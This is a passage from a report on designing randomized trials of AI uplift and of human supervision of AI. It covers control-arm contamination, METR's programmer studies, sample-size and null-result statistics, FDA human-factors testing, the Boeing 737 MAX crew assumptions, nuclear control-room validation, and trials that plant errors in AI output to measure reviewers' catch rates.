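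Investigators can at least blind the people who judge the work, as Hong and colleagues did with laboratory samples. Written work is harder to disguise. Zhang and colleagues found that answers from people who had AI were about 38 words longer and 22 percentage points more likely to include step-by-step lists. An assessor could learn to recognize that style after a few dozen answers. Investigators can check for this by asking assessors to guess which group each answer came from and publishing how often they were right. Scoring against an answer key avoids the problem, but only for questions with one right answer.

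### Contamination and spillover

Contamination occurs when people in the control arm use AI themselves. Spillover occurs when they benefit from it indirectly, for example when a participant with AI tells a friend in the control arm about a good method. Spillover is most likely among people who see one another regularly, such as classmates or colleagues.

Both usually make AI look less useful than it is. Suppose 50% of people succeed with AI and 30% without it, but a fifth of the control arm secretly uses AI and gets the full benefit. The control arm's success rate rises to 34%, and the measured uplift falls from 20 points to 16. This error is cautious when a company is claiming that its product helps people, but dangerous in a misuse trial, because it makes a harmful model look safer.

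If investigators know how many people cheated, they can correct for it. Dividing the 16 points by 0.8, the difference between the two arms in the share of people who used AI, recovers the original 20. This assumes that being assigned to an arm affects results only through the use of AI, so the correction fails if people in the control arm also became discouraged.

The table lists remedies that practitioners described to Paskov and colleagues or that appear in published trials and guidelines.

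| Remedy | What it does | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted laptops and blocked websites | Stops most AI use during sessions | Phones and computers at home; AI services missing from the block list |
| Staggered sessions and recruits from different places | Keeps the arms from meeting | Messages between sessions; differences between times of day if one arm always works in the morning |
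| Usage logs and screen recordings | Reveals AI use on the study's devices | AI use on any other device |
| Amnesty surveys, in which people can admit to cheating without a penalty | Reveals cheating that nobody caught | People who still don't admit it |
| Pay that does not depend on results | Removes a reason to cheat | Also removes a reason to try hard |
| Assigning whole classes or teams to one arm | Keeps shared tips within the arm | Fewer independent units to compare, so a less certain result |

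When people in the control arm admit to using AI, it is safer to keep everyone in their assigned arm for the main result and use the admissions to estimate how far that result could be off. People who turn to AI are probably not typical. They may be the ones who were stuck, and dropping them would then leave the control arm stronger than the AI arm, which still includes its own struggling participants. In the laboratory trial, four of the 76 people in the internet arm admitted using AI and seven did not answer. If all 11 had received the full benefit of AI and everyone else was honest, the measured effect would have been about a seventh smaller than the true one.

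Zhang and colleagues relied mostly on incentives to keep the groups apart. Their platform recorded every use of its own models but could not detect the use of others. They argue that most of the people doing written tasks had little reason to cheat, since they worked on site and earned an hourly wage with no bonus for good answers. That is plausible, but a real attacker has a strong motive to succeed, and a trial that reproduces that motive more closely also gives the control arm more reason to cheat.

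### Programmers who would not work without AI

A control arm also fails if people refuse to join it. METR has run into this problem in its trials with software developers.

In the first trial, Becker and colleagues recruited 16 experienced programmers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. METR paid the programmers $150 an hour. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The investigators then decided at random whether to allow AI for each task, so each programmer worked under both conditions. The trial compared 246 tasks.

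The programmers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval, 2% to 39%). Becker and colleagues found evidence for several causes, including too much optimism about the tools, the programmers' deep knowledge of their own projects, and unreliable AI output, less than 44% of which was accepted. Cheating does not explain the slowdown, because the investigators found only three cases in 54 screen recordings.

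That result is now dated. It describes tools from the first half of 2025, used by experts on code they knew extremely well, and Becker and colleagues warned at the time against applying it more widely. The gap between people's impressions of their speed and the measured times is still a reason not to replace a trial with a survey.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) announced in February that it did not trust the results. With AI, the returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more), so both intervals include no effect.

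The main problem was that some programmers and tasks were missing from the study. More programmers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

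Suppose half of a programmer's tasks take ten hours without AI and five with it, while the other half take ten hours either way. Across all the tasks, AI saves 25% of the time. If the programmer submits only tasks where AI makes no difference, even a perfectly run trial will find no saving. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower limit on the true speedup. The size of this bias depends on how well programmers can tell which tasks AI would speed up. They were wrong about the average effect in the first trial, so the bias may be smaller than their reluctance suggests.

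If programmers hold a task back before it is assigned, the comparison is still fair for the remaining tasks, but tasks left unfinished after assignment can make it unfair. Some programmers were less likely to finish tasks once they learned that AI was not allowed, and one finished none of those tasks. The completed tasks in the two groups may therefore differ in difficulty, even though tasks were assigned at random. Timing had also become unreliable, because some people worked on something else while an AI agent did the task.

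METR still believes, mainly from talking to participants, that AI was speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data very weak evidence of how much. It is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, which might persuade more people to agree to work without AI. It could also set the tasks itself so that participants couldn't hold any tasks back, but the work would be less realistic. A third option is to assign each programmer to use AI for everything or for nothing. This would also stop people from picking which tasks to include, but it would deter even more of the people who rely on AI and would need more participants. METR also plans to keep collecting data on ordinary use, to ask people about their productivity, and to test AI agents alone, none of which requires anyone to give up AI.

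In the survey, published in May, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had increased the value of their work. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how it worded the question. The median respondent also claimed to be three times as fast with AI. METR treats these figures with caution because only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and its own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. It also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. It could see the finished work of two, and concluded that both were exaggerating.

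The survey's salary question could also help investigators recruit people who are reluctant to join a control arm. The median respondent claimed they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month. METR suggests repeating the question and actually taking AI away from some people, so that respondents have a reason to answer honestly. Investigators could then learn how much they would have to pay to recruit the people who are now missing. That amount will probably rise as AI improves, because working without it will mean more extra work.

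## How many people, and what to measure

Participants are expensive, especially if investigators have to pay them to work without AI. Recruiting more people than necessary wastes money, but a trial with too few can cost nearly as much without answering its question. The right number depends on what the investigators measure and how small an effect they need to detect.

### Calculating the size of each arm

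When each participant either succeeds or fails, this formula gives roughly the number of people needed in each arm:

n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate investigators expect in the control arm, and p₂ is the rate in the AI arm they want to be able to detect. The term in square brackets measures how much outcomes vary by chance. It is largest when about half of people succeed and smallest when almost everyone succeeds or almost everyone fails. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the two rates, so detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many people.

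The other two terms, a and b, depend on how sure the investigators want to be. a depends on the significance level, which is the chance they accept of reporting an effect when none exists. For a 5% level in a one-sided test, a is 1.645. b depends on statistical power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of the planned size if it exists. For 90% power, b is 1.282.

Before Active Site's laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the AI arm to succeed in all three core tasks. With those rates, the formula gives 2.927² × 0.393 ÷ 0.216², or about 72 people per arm. A version that averages the two rates in part of the calculation gives 75, the number they planned for. They aimed to recruit 160 people in total, to allow for dropouts, and enrolled 153.

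The expected rates came from simulations based on pilot work. The investigators expected 53% of the internet arm to succeed at growing cells, and 55% did. But they expected 58.5% to succeed at assembling DNA and 42% at producing the virus, and only 18% and 12% did. Because the primary outcome required success in all three tasks, these errors compounded, and only 6.6% of the internet arm achieved it. Detecting a doubling of that rate, to 13.2%, would take about 347 people per arm, roughly four and a half times as many as Active Site recruited. At 80% power, about 250 per arm would be enough, but the trial would miss a real doubling one time in five.

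*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance level of 0.005, which would require even more people. The table gives the approximate number of people per arm at 90% power. Two-sided tests, which can also detect harm from AI, are more common in most fields and require more people at the same significance level.

| Success rates to tell apart | One-sided, 0.05 | One-sided, 0.005 | Two-sided, 0.005 |
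|---|---|---|---|
| 18.8% and 40.4% | 72 | 125 | 141 |
| 6.6% and 13.2% | 347 | 602 | 676 |

The stricter level therefore adds about 74% to the size of a one-sided trial. That is practical for an online survey but not for a laboratory study in which each person needs a bench for eight weeks. A wrong guess about the control arm's success rate harms a trial far more than the choice of level does, so a larger pilot may be the best use of the first part of the budget. Medical investigators sometimes check the overall success rate partway through a trial, without looking at the arms separately, and recruit more people if it is low. Active Site assigned everyone in a single batch, so it couldn't easily have done this.

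### What a null result rules out

"No significant difference" means that the data would not be surprising if AI had no effect, but the same data might also be unsurprising if AI had a large effect. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that, because so few people succeeded in the internet arm, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

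Small trials also tend to exaggerate the effects they find. With five successes in the internet arm, a statistically significant result would have required at least 13 in the AI arm, a success rate more than two and a half times as high. If AI really doubled the success rate, a trial with that control result could have reached significance only by overestimating the effect.

A confidence interval is more useful than a label of "significant" or "not significant" because it gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. Suppose two trials each find that 8% of people succeed with AI and 8% without it. In the first, six of 75 people succeed in each arm, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from about 0.34 to 2.96, so AI could have cut the success rate by two thirds or nearly tripled it. In the second, 120 of 1,500 succeed in each arm, and the interval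 runs from 0.78 to 1.27. Both trials found "no significant difference", but only the second is good evidence that the effect is small.

The choice between a ratio and a difference matters here too. The laboratory trial could not rule out a doubling of the success rate. But a method suited to small numbers, applied to the same counts, gives a range for the difference from about 10 percentage points in favour of the internet arm to 7 points in favour of the AI arm. That range excludes both the 21.6-point gain the investigators had planned for and the median forecast of a 15-point gain, at least for those beginners and those models. The trial was therefore more informative than the phrase "underpowered null result" suggests.

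Investigators who want to show that a model gives little help should plan for that from the start, by choosing the largest uplift they would tolerate and recruiting enough people to rule out anything larger. If both arms would succeed 6.6% of the time, ruling out a gain of 6.6 percentage points takes about 240 people per arm, at the same significance level and power as before. An ordinary trial that is too small can produce "no significant difference" even when the model is dangerous. If a trial of this kind is too small, it fails to rule out the danger, so a company that wants a reassuring result has a reason to pay for a large one.

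The *Principles and Guidelines* paper also recommends reporting effect sizes with confidence intervals and checking whether the result holds under different analytical choices. If investigators do this, the choice between significance thresholds of 0.05 and 0.005 matters less, because readers can see how precise the estimate is and apply their own standard.

### How medical-device makers look for use errors

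Manufacturers of medical devices test much smaller groups, because they want to find faults in a design rather than estimate an effect. The method comes from *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), non-binding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, which revised it on 3 August 2026. According to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), the revision aligns the definitions with international standards but leaves the main expectations for testing unchanged. One of those standards, IEC 62366-1, sets out a general framework for the same kind of work, and other regulators widely accept it, according to Emergo by UL (2023).

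A manufacturer first lists the critical tasks, which are those that could cause serious harm if done wrong or not done at all. The FDA gives more weight to the severity of the harm than to its likelihood, because the probability of a use error is very hard to determine and many errors are found only by watching people use the device.

The final test, at the end of development, usually takes place in simulated conditions, for example with a manikin instead of a patient. At least 15 people from each group of users perform every critical task. Nurses and patients count as separate groups if both will use the device, and the manufacturer's own employees normally can't take part. Participants receive the same training as real users, then take a break of at least an hour, because people forget what they have learned. Investigators must not ask them to think aloud, since people wouldn't do so in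 real use.

Observers record use errors and also close calls, in which someone makes a mistake but corrects it before it can do harm. Afterwards they interview the participants about what went wrong. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, three people began flushing an infusion line while it was still attached to the patient. They explained that the options on the screen had confused them, and two people who had done the task correctly said the same. The manufacturer could learn from these interviews what to fix, which it could not have learned from an error count alone. It redesigned the screen, and nobody made the error in the next test.

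Some errors can't be fixed this way. In another example, several people read the warning but still skipped the disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger, because they didn't normally use one. The FDA would accept the remaining risk because another redesign would probably not change their behaviour and the device's benefits outweigh that risk. But a manufacturer can't dismiss an error on a critical task by promising better instructions or more training, unless it tests them and finds they work.

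Slides from the National Academies note that the FDA does not accept a target such as 90% of first-time users programming a pump in under five minutes. Manufacturers had claimed to beat such targets without explaining the risk from the remaining failures. The test for child-resistant packaging takes almost the opposite approach, with fixed pass marks.

The number 15 comes from a 2003 experiment in which 60 people used a piece of software. Random samples of 15 users found at least 90% of the known problems, and 97% on average. Design Science's *HFES Health Care Symposium 2025* points out that the software was a timesheet program on a desktop computer, so the figure may not apply to an insulin pump. The known problems were only those that had already come up, so a fault that affects one user in a thousand would probably not have been among them. The FDA says that the assumptions behind such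 estimates do not reflect the real world, and calls 15 a practical minimum.

If none of 15 participants makes a particular error, that is weak evidence that the error is rare. If 18% of all users would make it, the chance that all 15 participants avoid it is 0.82¹⁵, or about 5%, so at the usual 95% standard the true rate could be as high as 18%. If one user in 20 would make the error, there is a 46% chance that none of the 15 does. To show by the same standard that the rate is below 1%, investigators would need to test 299 people and find that none makes the error.

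For an AI system, 15 participants may be too few even to find common faults. Every participant in a pump test sees the same screens, but a chatbot can give different answers to similar questions, so the investigators are sampling answers as well as people. The rules on when to test again also fit AI systems poorly. FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026) describes a company that improves the algorithm in software for detecting lesions. The company doesn't have to submit a new usability test because the user interface stays the same. Chatbot users interact mostly with the model's answers, so a new model in effect changes the interface.

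The guidance also treats sabotage and other deliberate misuse as "abnormal use", so a device test can't measure uplift for attackers. Investigators can still adopt its search for causes, much as Rodriguez and colleagues did when they reviewed the laboratory notebooks.

### Choosing an outcome measure

Final success is usually closest to what a decision-maker cares about, but measuring only that discards a lot of information. Suppose the council's briefings average 68 with the assistant and 61 without it, and marks have a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of 15. With a one-sided 5% significance level and 90% power, the council needs about 79 people per arm to detect the difference in average marks. If it records only whether each briefing reaches a pass mark of 65, it needs about 122 per arm, because a 64 counts the same as a 30.

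Measuring intermediate steps recovers some of that information. The laboratory trial registered one milestone for each task, such as keeping cells alive through one round of growth instead of three. The AI arm reached the milestone more often in every task except producing the virus. But most milestones came late in the task, so they couldn't separate people who had nearly reached them from people who had barely started, and the investigators later split the tasks into smaller steps. Somebody who understands the harm also needs to weight the steps, because ordering the right materials may be a large part of the work in one task and trivial in another.

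The time people take on a task is easy to record but hard to interpret. The FDA counts it only when speed matters to the patient, as with a defibrillator. Averages that include only people who finished, like those in RAND's cyberattack trial, can also mislead. For the cell-growing task, Hong and colleagues instead compared how long people in each arm went without succeeding, up to the end of the trial, so that people who never succeeded still counted.

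Blinded expert judges can assess qualities that no instrument can measure, such as whether a briefing deals with the strongest objection to a plan. At least two judges should mark each piece, because disagreement between markers adds noise. If this noise doubles the variance of the marks, the trial needs twice as many people. Judges can agree and still measure the wrong thing. The *Principles and Guidelines* paper warns, for example, against scores that cover only the part of a task that AI makes easier.

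### Describing behaviour or testing a claim

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) argue that uplift studies should mainly describe how AI changes people's behaviour. They recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico who had never worked in a biology laboratory. All ten had the internet, and five also had ChatGPT o1. They had to get harmless bacteria to produce proinsulin, a precursor of insulin. The task took three days, and anyone who failed could try again. A specialist gave brief guidance to people who got stuck.

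| Measure of success | ChatGPT and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three days at the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Completed all three days within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Laboratory analysis confirmed the proinsulin | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Even the largest of these gaps could easily be due to chance. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur about a quarter of the time. Romero-Severson and colleagues say that their results are consistent with uplift but that the study was too small to establish it.

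They think this will be true of most such studies, because people differ widely in aptitude and motivation and laboratory work is expensive. They would divide a task into independent segments, so that someone who fails one can still attempt the next, and record the number and type of mistakes in each, rather than pursue statistical power. Several observers would separately note how participants use the AI system, and these notes would count as much as the numbers.

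In early sessions, Romero-Severson and colleagues watched volunteers use a version of ChatGPT that worked with video and voice. It often told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. The volunteers found the voice and video distracting and mostly went back to text. ChatGPT o1 seemed to fix the problem with the buttons, but its long answers slowed people down. After seeing the confusion over equipment, the researchers suggested a ​possible safeguard that they could not have found from a success rate alone, which is to have models refuse detailed instructions for operating common laboratory machines. They also propose turning the points where AI helps into benchmarks that developers could run on every new model.

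Their design proposals are less convincing. They suggest that the AI arm should have about 1/p people, where p is the probability that an attacker would give up after a failure. If p is 1%, the arm needs at least 100 people, so that the study can detect uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. But it is unclear why an attacker's persistence should determine how often AI helps. Even if it did, 100 people would give only a 63% chance of seeing at least one case, and without a large control arm nobody could tell whether AI had caused it.

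They also recommend tasks that hardly anyone in the control arm can complete. This is sound if AI greatly raises the success rate. Detecting a rise from 2% to 22% takes about 41 people per arm, whereas detecting one from 40% to 60% takes about 103. But if AI only doubles a very low success rate, a hard task requires a much larger trial, as Active Site found.

Investigators have a reason to name one outcome in advance. If a system has no effect and they test 20 independent measures at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. The Los Alamos table shows how easily this could happen without dishonesty. A reader would think AI tripled the success rate after seeing only the first row, but that it helped one extra person after seeing only the second.

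Romero-Severson and colleagues reply that regulators do not currently need a single "go/no-go" answer from uplift studies. That is hard to accept when a company with a financial interest in the answer has to decide whether its model has crossed a capability threshold. Detailed descriptions give the company more room to choose the interpretation it likes than a single answer would.

A trial can do both if it names one primary outcome and plans in advance what observers will record. The primary outcome doesn't have to be pass or fail. If Active Site had registered the furthest step each person reached as its primary outcome, the AI arm's lead at 21 of the 22 steps would be stronger evidence.

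### Combining several tasks in one estimate

When each task has few successes, investigators can also analyse the tasks together, as Hong and colleagues did. Separate analyses give very uncertain estimates. Adding all the successes together gives a more precise estimate, but assumes that AI helps equally with every task. Hong and colleagues used a Bayesian model that compromises between the two, an approach called partial pooling.

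A Bayesian model starts with a range of plausible effects, called a prior, and updates it using the data. With partial pooling, it also estimates the average effect across tasks and how much the effects vary, then moves each task's estimate towards that average, moving it most for tasks with the least data. Suppose AI appears to lower success in one task by 10 points, while the average across tasks is a gain of 10. If the typical chance error in that task's result is twice the typical difference between a task's true effect and the average, the model gives the task's own result one fifth of the weight and the average four fifths, and estimates a gain of 6 points for that task.

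This is why the model gave a 78% probability that AI helps people complete the core sequence, even though the AI arm did slightly worse on it. The AI arm did better on most of the individual tasks, so the model attributed most of that deficit to chance.

That is reasonable only if nobody has a reason to expect AI to be unusually good or bad at one of the tasks. The prior also matters, because five tasks provide little information about how much effects vary. Hong and colleagues chose priors that only weakly discourage extreme effects, but the results still depend partly on them. The estimates for individual tasks also changed with the choice of model.

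The DNA task fits these assumptions least well, because the models gave worse advice about it than about growing cells. Partial pooling still raises the estimate for that task because of the results on the others. Analysts could give the DNA task a separate effect, but that would leave only four tasks for estimating the average.

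## Testing whether people can supervise the system

Many organizations plan to have an AI system do the work and a person check it. For example, a radiologist might confirm the system's reading of a scan, or a programmer might approve the code it wrote. A trial of this arrangement has to measure what people do when the system is wrong.

Finding out how many of an AI system's errors get past a human reviewer requires testing the two together. Suppose the system gets 5% of cases wrong, and experts working alone miss 10% of problems. If the two kinds of failure were unrelated, 0.5% of cases would still be wrong after review. But a case that misleads the system may mislead the expert for the same reason. An expert who sees a confident answer first may also look less hard for another one, and an expert who has just approved 200 correct answers may barely look at all. If all this raises the expert's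 miss rate to 60%, then 3% of cases stay wrong, six times the estimate from testing the system and the expert separately.

People show automation bias when they act on a wrong suggestion or overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm. They can also make the opposite mistake and reject or ignore a correct suggestion. Wang and Baiocchi note that researchers often call this algorithmic aversion or, in medicine, alert fatigue. To show that a suggestion caused a mistake, investigators need a comparison group that handles the same cases without the suggestion. If 80% of unaided doctors get a case right, but only 55% do after seeing a wrong suggestion, the suggestion accounts for 25 percentage points of the 45% error rate. The other 20 points come from doctors who would probably have been wrong anyway.

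### What Boeing assumed about pilots

A manufacturer can test people and still miss the danger, as Boeing did with its 737 MAX. The aircraft's MCAS software automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the oncoming air. In October 2018, a faulty reading from one sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight, which crashed, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after a similar fault, killing 157.

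The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, reviewed Boeing's assessment of this hazard in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). It found that Boeing had assumed pilots would readily recognize an unwanted movement of the tail, counter it immediately without exceptional skill or strength, and follow a memorized procedure if it continued. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions. Boeing therefore classified the hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic" and carries less demanding safety requirements.

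Boeing also tested pilots on the failure in a simulator. It made the tail move as MCAS would move it, so the pilots saw a control wheel turning, felt the controls grow heavier and saw the nose drop. But it did not simulate the bad sensor reading that would cause the movement. On the accident flights, that reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The accident pilots therefore faced several problems at once, with no indication of which to deal with first, rather than the single problem with clear symptoms that Boeing had simulated.

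The Lion Air crew faced more than 20 automatic nose-down movements over about six minutes and did not fully counter the last few. A different crew had the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. It took them several movements to recognize the problem, but they then switched off the motor that moves the tail and landed safely. The NTSB found that none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed.

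In September 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted manufacturers of the MAX and other airliners to consider every alert that a failure could set off, and to change the design, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as assumed. It asked the FAA to tell foreign regulators about the problem, develop methods for validating assumptions about pilots, and write those methods into its rules. It also wanted standards for systems that show pilots which failure matters most. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had already reported that the methods for validating human responses needed improvement.

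An AI trial would repeat Boeing's mistake if it showed a radiologist one wrong reading on a quiet afternoon and recorded whether she noticed. In a hospital, the wrong reading might be the 60th she checks that day and arrive during a phone call, and the same fault might also have corrupted the patient's summary. Investigators should start with the cause of an error and reproduce everything that cause would change on the user's screen.

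### The rule on flight-crew error

The main US rule on this subject is section 25.1302 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew* (current text in the eCFR). A manufacturer must show that trained, qualified crew members can safely do every task the equipment is meant for, using each system alone and in combination with the others. The equipment must give clear information, behave predictably and let the crew intervene. As far as practicable, it must also help them manage errors that can reasonably be expected in service. This last requirement does not cover errors due to poor manual flying, recklessness, malice or duress.

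The rule puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer but doesn't specify an experiment or a pass mark. The FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), a non-binding guide to the rule, advises manufacturers to agree with the regulator early on which features need extra scrutiny. Scrutiny should rise with a feature's novelty, its complexity and the number of other systems it interacts with. Most AI systems that advise professionals would score high on all three. The guide also lets manufacturers assume that crews have been trained on the equipment. This is reasonable for airline pilots, whose licences depend on that training, but a company selling a chatbot to hospitals can't assume that doctors have been trained to use it.

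### How regulators tested crews on the revised MAX

Before the MAX returned to service, Boeing had to show that its redesigned software complied with section 25.1302. The crew tests took place in the week of 2 December 2019, with pilots from Southwest, American, United and Aeromexico, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020). Four crews, each with a captain and a first officer, flew realistic scenarios in a simulator without instructions to perform particular actions (FAA, 2020). The organizers chose the crews to represent the range of airline pilots who would fly the aircraft. European and Canadian specialists observed the tests.

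Boeing proposed seven scenarios, which the FAA accepted, including one in which a sensor vane broke off during take-off and another in which a flight computer moved the tail when it shouldn't. This time Boeing rightly picked scenarios because crews would find the failures hard to detect and manage. The tests were used to examine workload, look for errors that the engineers' analysis had missed, and check the assumptions about pilots behind the new software.

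Four crews is a small sample. Each flew at least four of the seven scenarios, so there may have been as few as 16 runs, an average of between two and three per scenario. If one crew in five would mishandle a failure, there is a 41% chance that four crews would all handle it correctly. GAMA (2023), a manufacturers' trade association, later included pilot response time and the choice of representative pilots among the twelve topics in its own recommendations.

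In addition to using these tests, the FAA required a design in which safe flight would no longer depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure. The revised MCAS compares two sensors, acts only once for each event, and leaves the pilots enough control to overcome it. This may be the most useful precedent for AI. If a trial shows that people can't reliably catch an error in time, the developer can change the system so that safety doesn't depend on their catching it.

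Foreign regulators had suggested letting pilots silence a false stick shaker warning by pulling its circuit breaker. FAA crews tried this in a smaller set of tests, covering 42 cases. They could eventually reach the breaker, but not with their seat belts and shoulder harnesses properly fastened, and reaching for it badly distracted them from flying. One had to leave his seat. In one case, pulling the wrong breaker stopped the shaking but created new hazards that were hard to notice. The FAA rejected the procedure. A stop button for an AI system should be tested in the same way, because people in a hurry may be unable to use a button that is included in the design.

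Training requirements changed too. After a 2019 evaluation of an early version of the new software, an FAA board concluded that pilots needed only ground training. In September 2020, the FAA and regulators from Brazil, Canada and Europe finished testing the proposed training on pilots with varied experience of the MAX, and concluded that pilots also needed simulator sessions.

Some of the later testing remains in dispute. Shepardson (2020), in *Boeing 'inappropriately coached' pilots in 737 MAX testing*, reported on an investigation in which Republican staff of a US Senate committee alleged that Boeing coached test pilots in 2020, and that Boeing and FAA officials had decided in advance to confirm an old assumption about reaction times. These test pilots were not the airline crews of the previous December. The FAA replied that it was confident the design changes had dealt with the safety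 issues behind both accidents (China Daily, 2020), but that doesn't answer the complaint about coaching. A pilot who knows a particular failure is coming will react faster than one who doesn't, so whoever runs such a test should keep the developer away from the participants.

### Testing a whole control room

Nuclear regulators expect a broader test, called integrated system validation, which treats the equipment, software, procedures and operators as one system. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes it in *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (2012), better known as NUREG-0711, which its staff use to review new and modified control rooms.

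The participants are operating crews rather than engineers or instructors, and the organizers may not pick only the best crews. They work both at normal staffing and at the minimum the plant allows. The simulator reproduces the complete control room, and its displays must change as the plant's would. Scenarios include ordinary operation, accidents, broken equipment, and failures of the instruments and displays.

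NUREG-0711 also warns against filling the sample with scenarios that are easy to stage, likely to go well or familiar from textbooks. Boeing's original simulator test would have gone against this advice, because it simulated the tail movement without the accompanying alerts, which was about the easiest version of the failure to recognize.

The evaluators set their measures and acceptance criteria before the test. They record what happens to the plant, such as whether the temperature stays within limits, and whether operators do the necessary tasks correctly and on time. They also measure workload and situation awareness, meaning whether the operators know what the plant is doing. One way to measure awareness is to freeze the simulator, hide the displays and ask the operators about the state of the plant. Some measures help to explain problems. Others are pass/fail, and if the design fails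 one of these, the designers have to resolve the problem before the regulator can accept the design.

The different measures reduce the chance that someone passes by luck. A crew might keep the reactor safe while misunderstanding the fault, and would fail in a slightly different accident. Likewise, a doctor may reject an AI system's wrong diagnosis because she dislikes the system, which is little evidence that she would catch the next error. Asking participants why they accepted or rejected each answer would help to distinguish understanding from luck.

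Nuclear validation is limited by the small number of crews who take part. The crews also know that a simulator session probably includes a fault, so they are more alert than they would be on a night shift after many uneventful weeks. AI investigators can do better because they can often test the checker on thousands of ordinary cases.

### Planting errors in the AI system's output

In a supervision trial, investigators insert known errors into the AI system's output at a known rate, then measure how many errors people catch and how many correct outputs they wrongly reject. Where possible, the errors should come from the system's own past mistakes, since invented errors may be too obvious. It also helps to prepare a correct and a faulty version of each case and randomly choose which one each person sees. Otherwise, the faulty cases might be harder than the correct ones.

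Suppose a software company wants to know whether a banner urging caution helps programmers review AI-written code. It assigns 20 programmers to review with the banner and 20 without it. Each programmer checks 100 code changes, ten of which contain a planted fault, so each group reviews 200 faulty changes and 1,800 correct ones.

| | Without banner | With banner |
|---|---|---|
| Faults caught | 140 of 200 (70%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |
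| Correct changes wrongly rejected | 180 of 1,800 (10%) | 720 of 1,800 (40%) |
| All decisions correct | 88% | 63% |

A company that measured only the catch rate would adopt the banner, while one that measured only overall accuracy would drop it. Neither measure is adequate. For example, a programmer who approved everything without reading it would have an overall accuracy of 90%, higher than either group's.

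Signal detection theory offers a way to tell whether the banner made people better at spotting faults or only more suspicious. Its measure is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of faults caught, F is the share of correct changes rejected, and z converts each share into a position on the bell curve. A higher d′ means people are better at telling faulty changes from correct ones. Here d′ is 0.52 + 1.28 = 1.81 without the banner (the terms are rounded) and 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53 with it. With the banner, programmers rejected more changes, both faulty and correct, and became slightly worse at telling the two apart.

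The banner could still be worth having. Suppose a missed fault takes 50 hours to repair and a wrong rejection wastes one hour. If 1% of real changes are faulty, mistakes take up about 249 hours per 1,000 changes without the banner and 446 with it. If 10% are faulty, they take up 1,590 hours without it and 860 with it. The banner saves time overall once more than about 3% of changes are faulty.

This calculation assumes that people catch the same share of faults however rare the faults are, which is often untrue. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) found that people looking for objects in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. A trial with many planted errors can therefore make supervision look better than it will be with a system that seldom fails. As AI systems improve, the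 remaining errors may become harder to catch simply because they are rarer.

But a realistic fault rate makes a trial much less precise. With 200 faults, the 95% margin of error on a 70% catch rate is about six percentage points. If only 1% of changes were faulty, each group would see 20 faults and the margin would be about 20 points. The true margins would be wider in both cases, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. A sensible compromise is to test most participants at a high fault rate and a smaller group for longer at a realistic rate, to see how far the catch rate falls.

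Workload matters because people who supervise a system usually have other work to do. In experiments that Raja Parasuraman and colleagues published in 1993, people who monitored an automated system while handling two other tasks missed many of its failures, but people who only had to monitor it caught nearly all of them. Time on task also matters. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth showed that people watching for rare signals, much as radar operators did, began to miss more of them within half an hour. Investigators could test both effects by randomly assigning some reviewers to 20 cases an hour and others to 60, and spreading the planted errors evenly across the shift. Managers could then use the results to set limits, such as a maximum number of cases per shift.

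Testers can keep planting errors after the trial ends. Airport security services already insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage to check whether screeners are paying attention. A hospital could similarly plant errors in AI readings, as long as the software reveals each one before anyone acts on it.

### Trials in which people checked AI output

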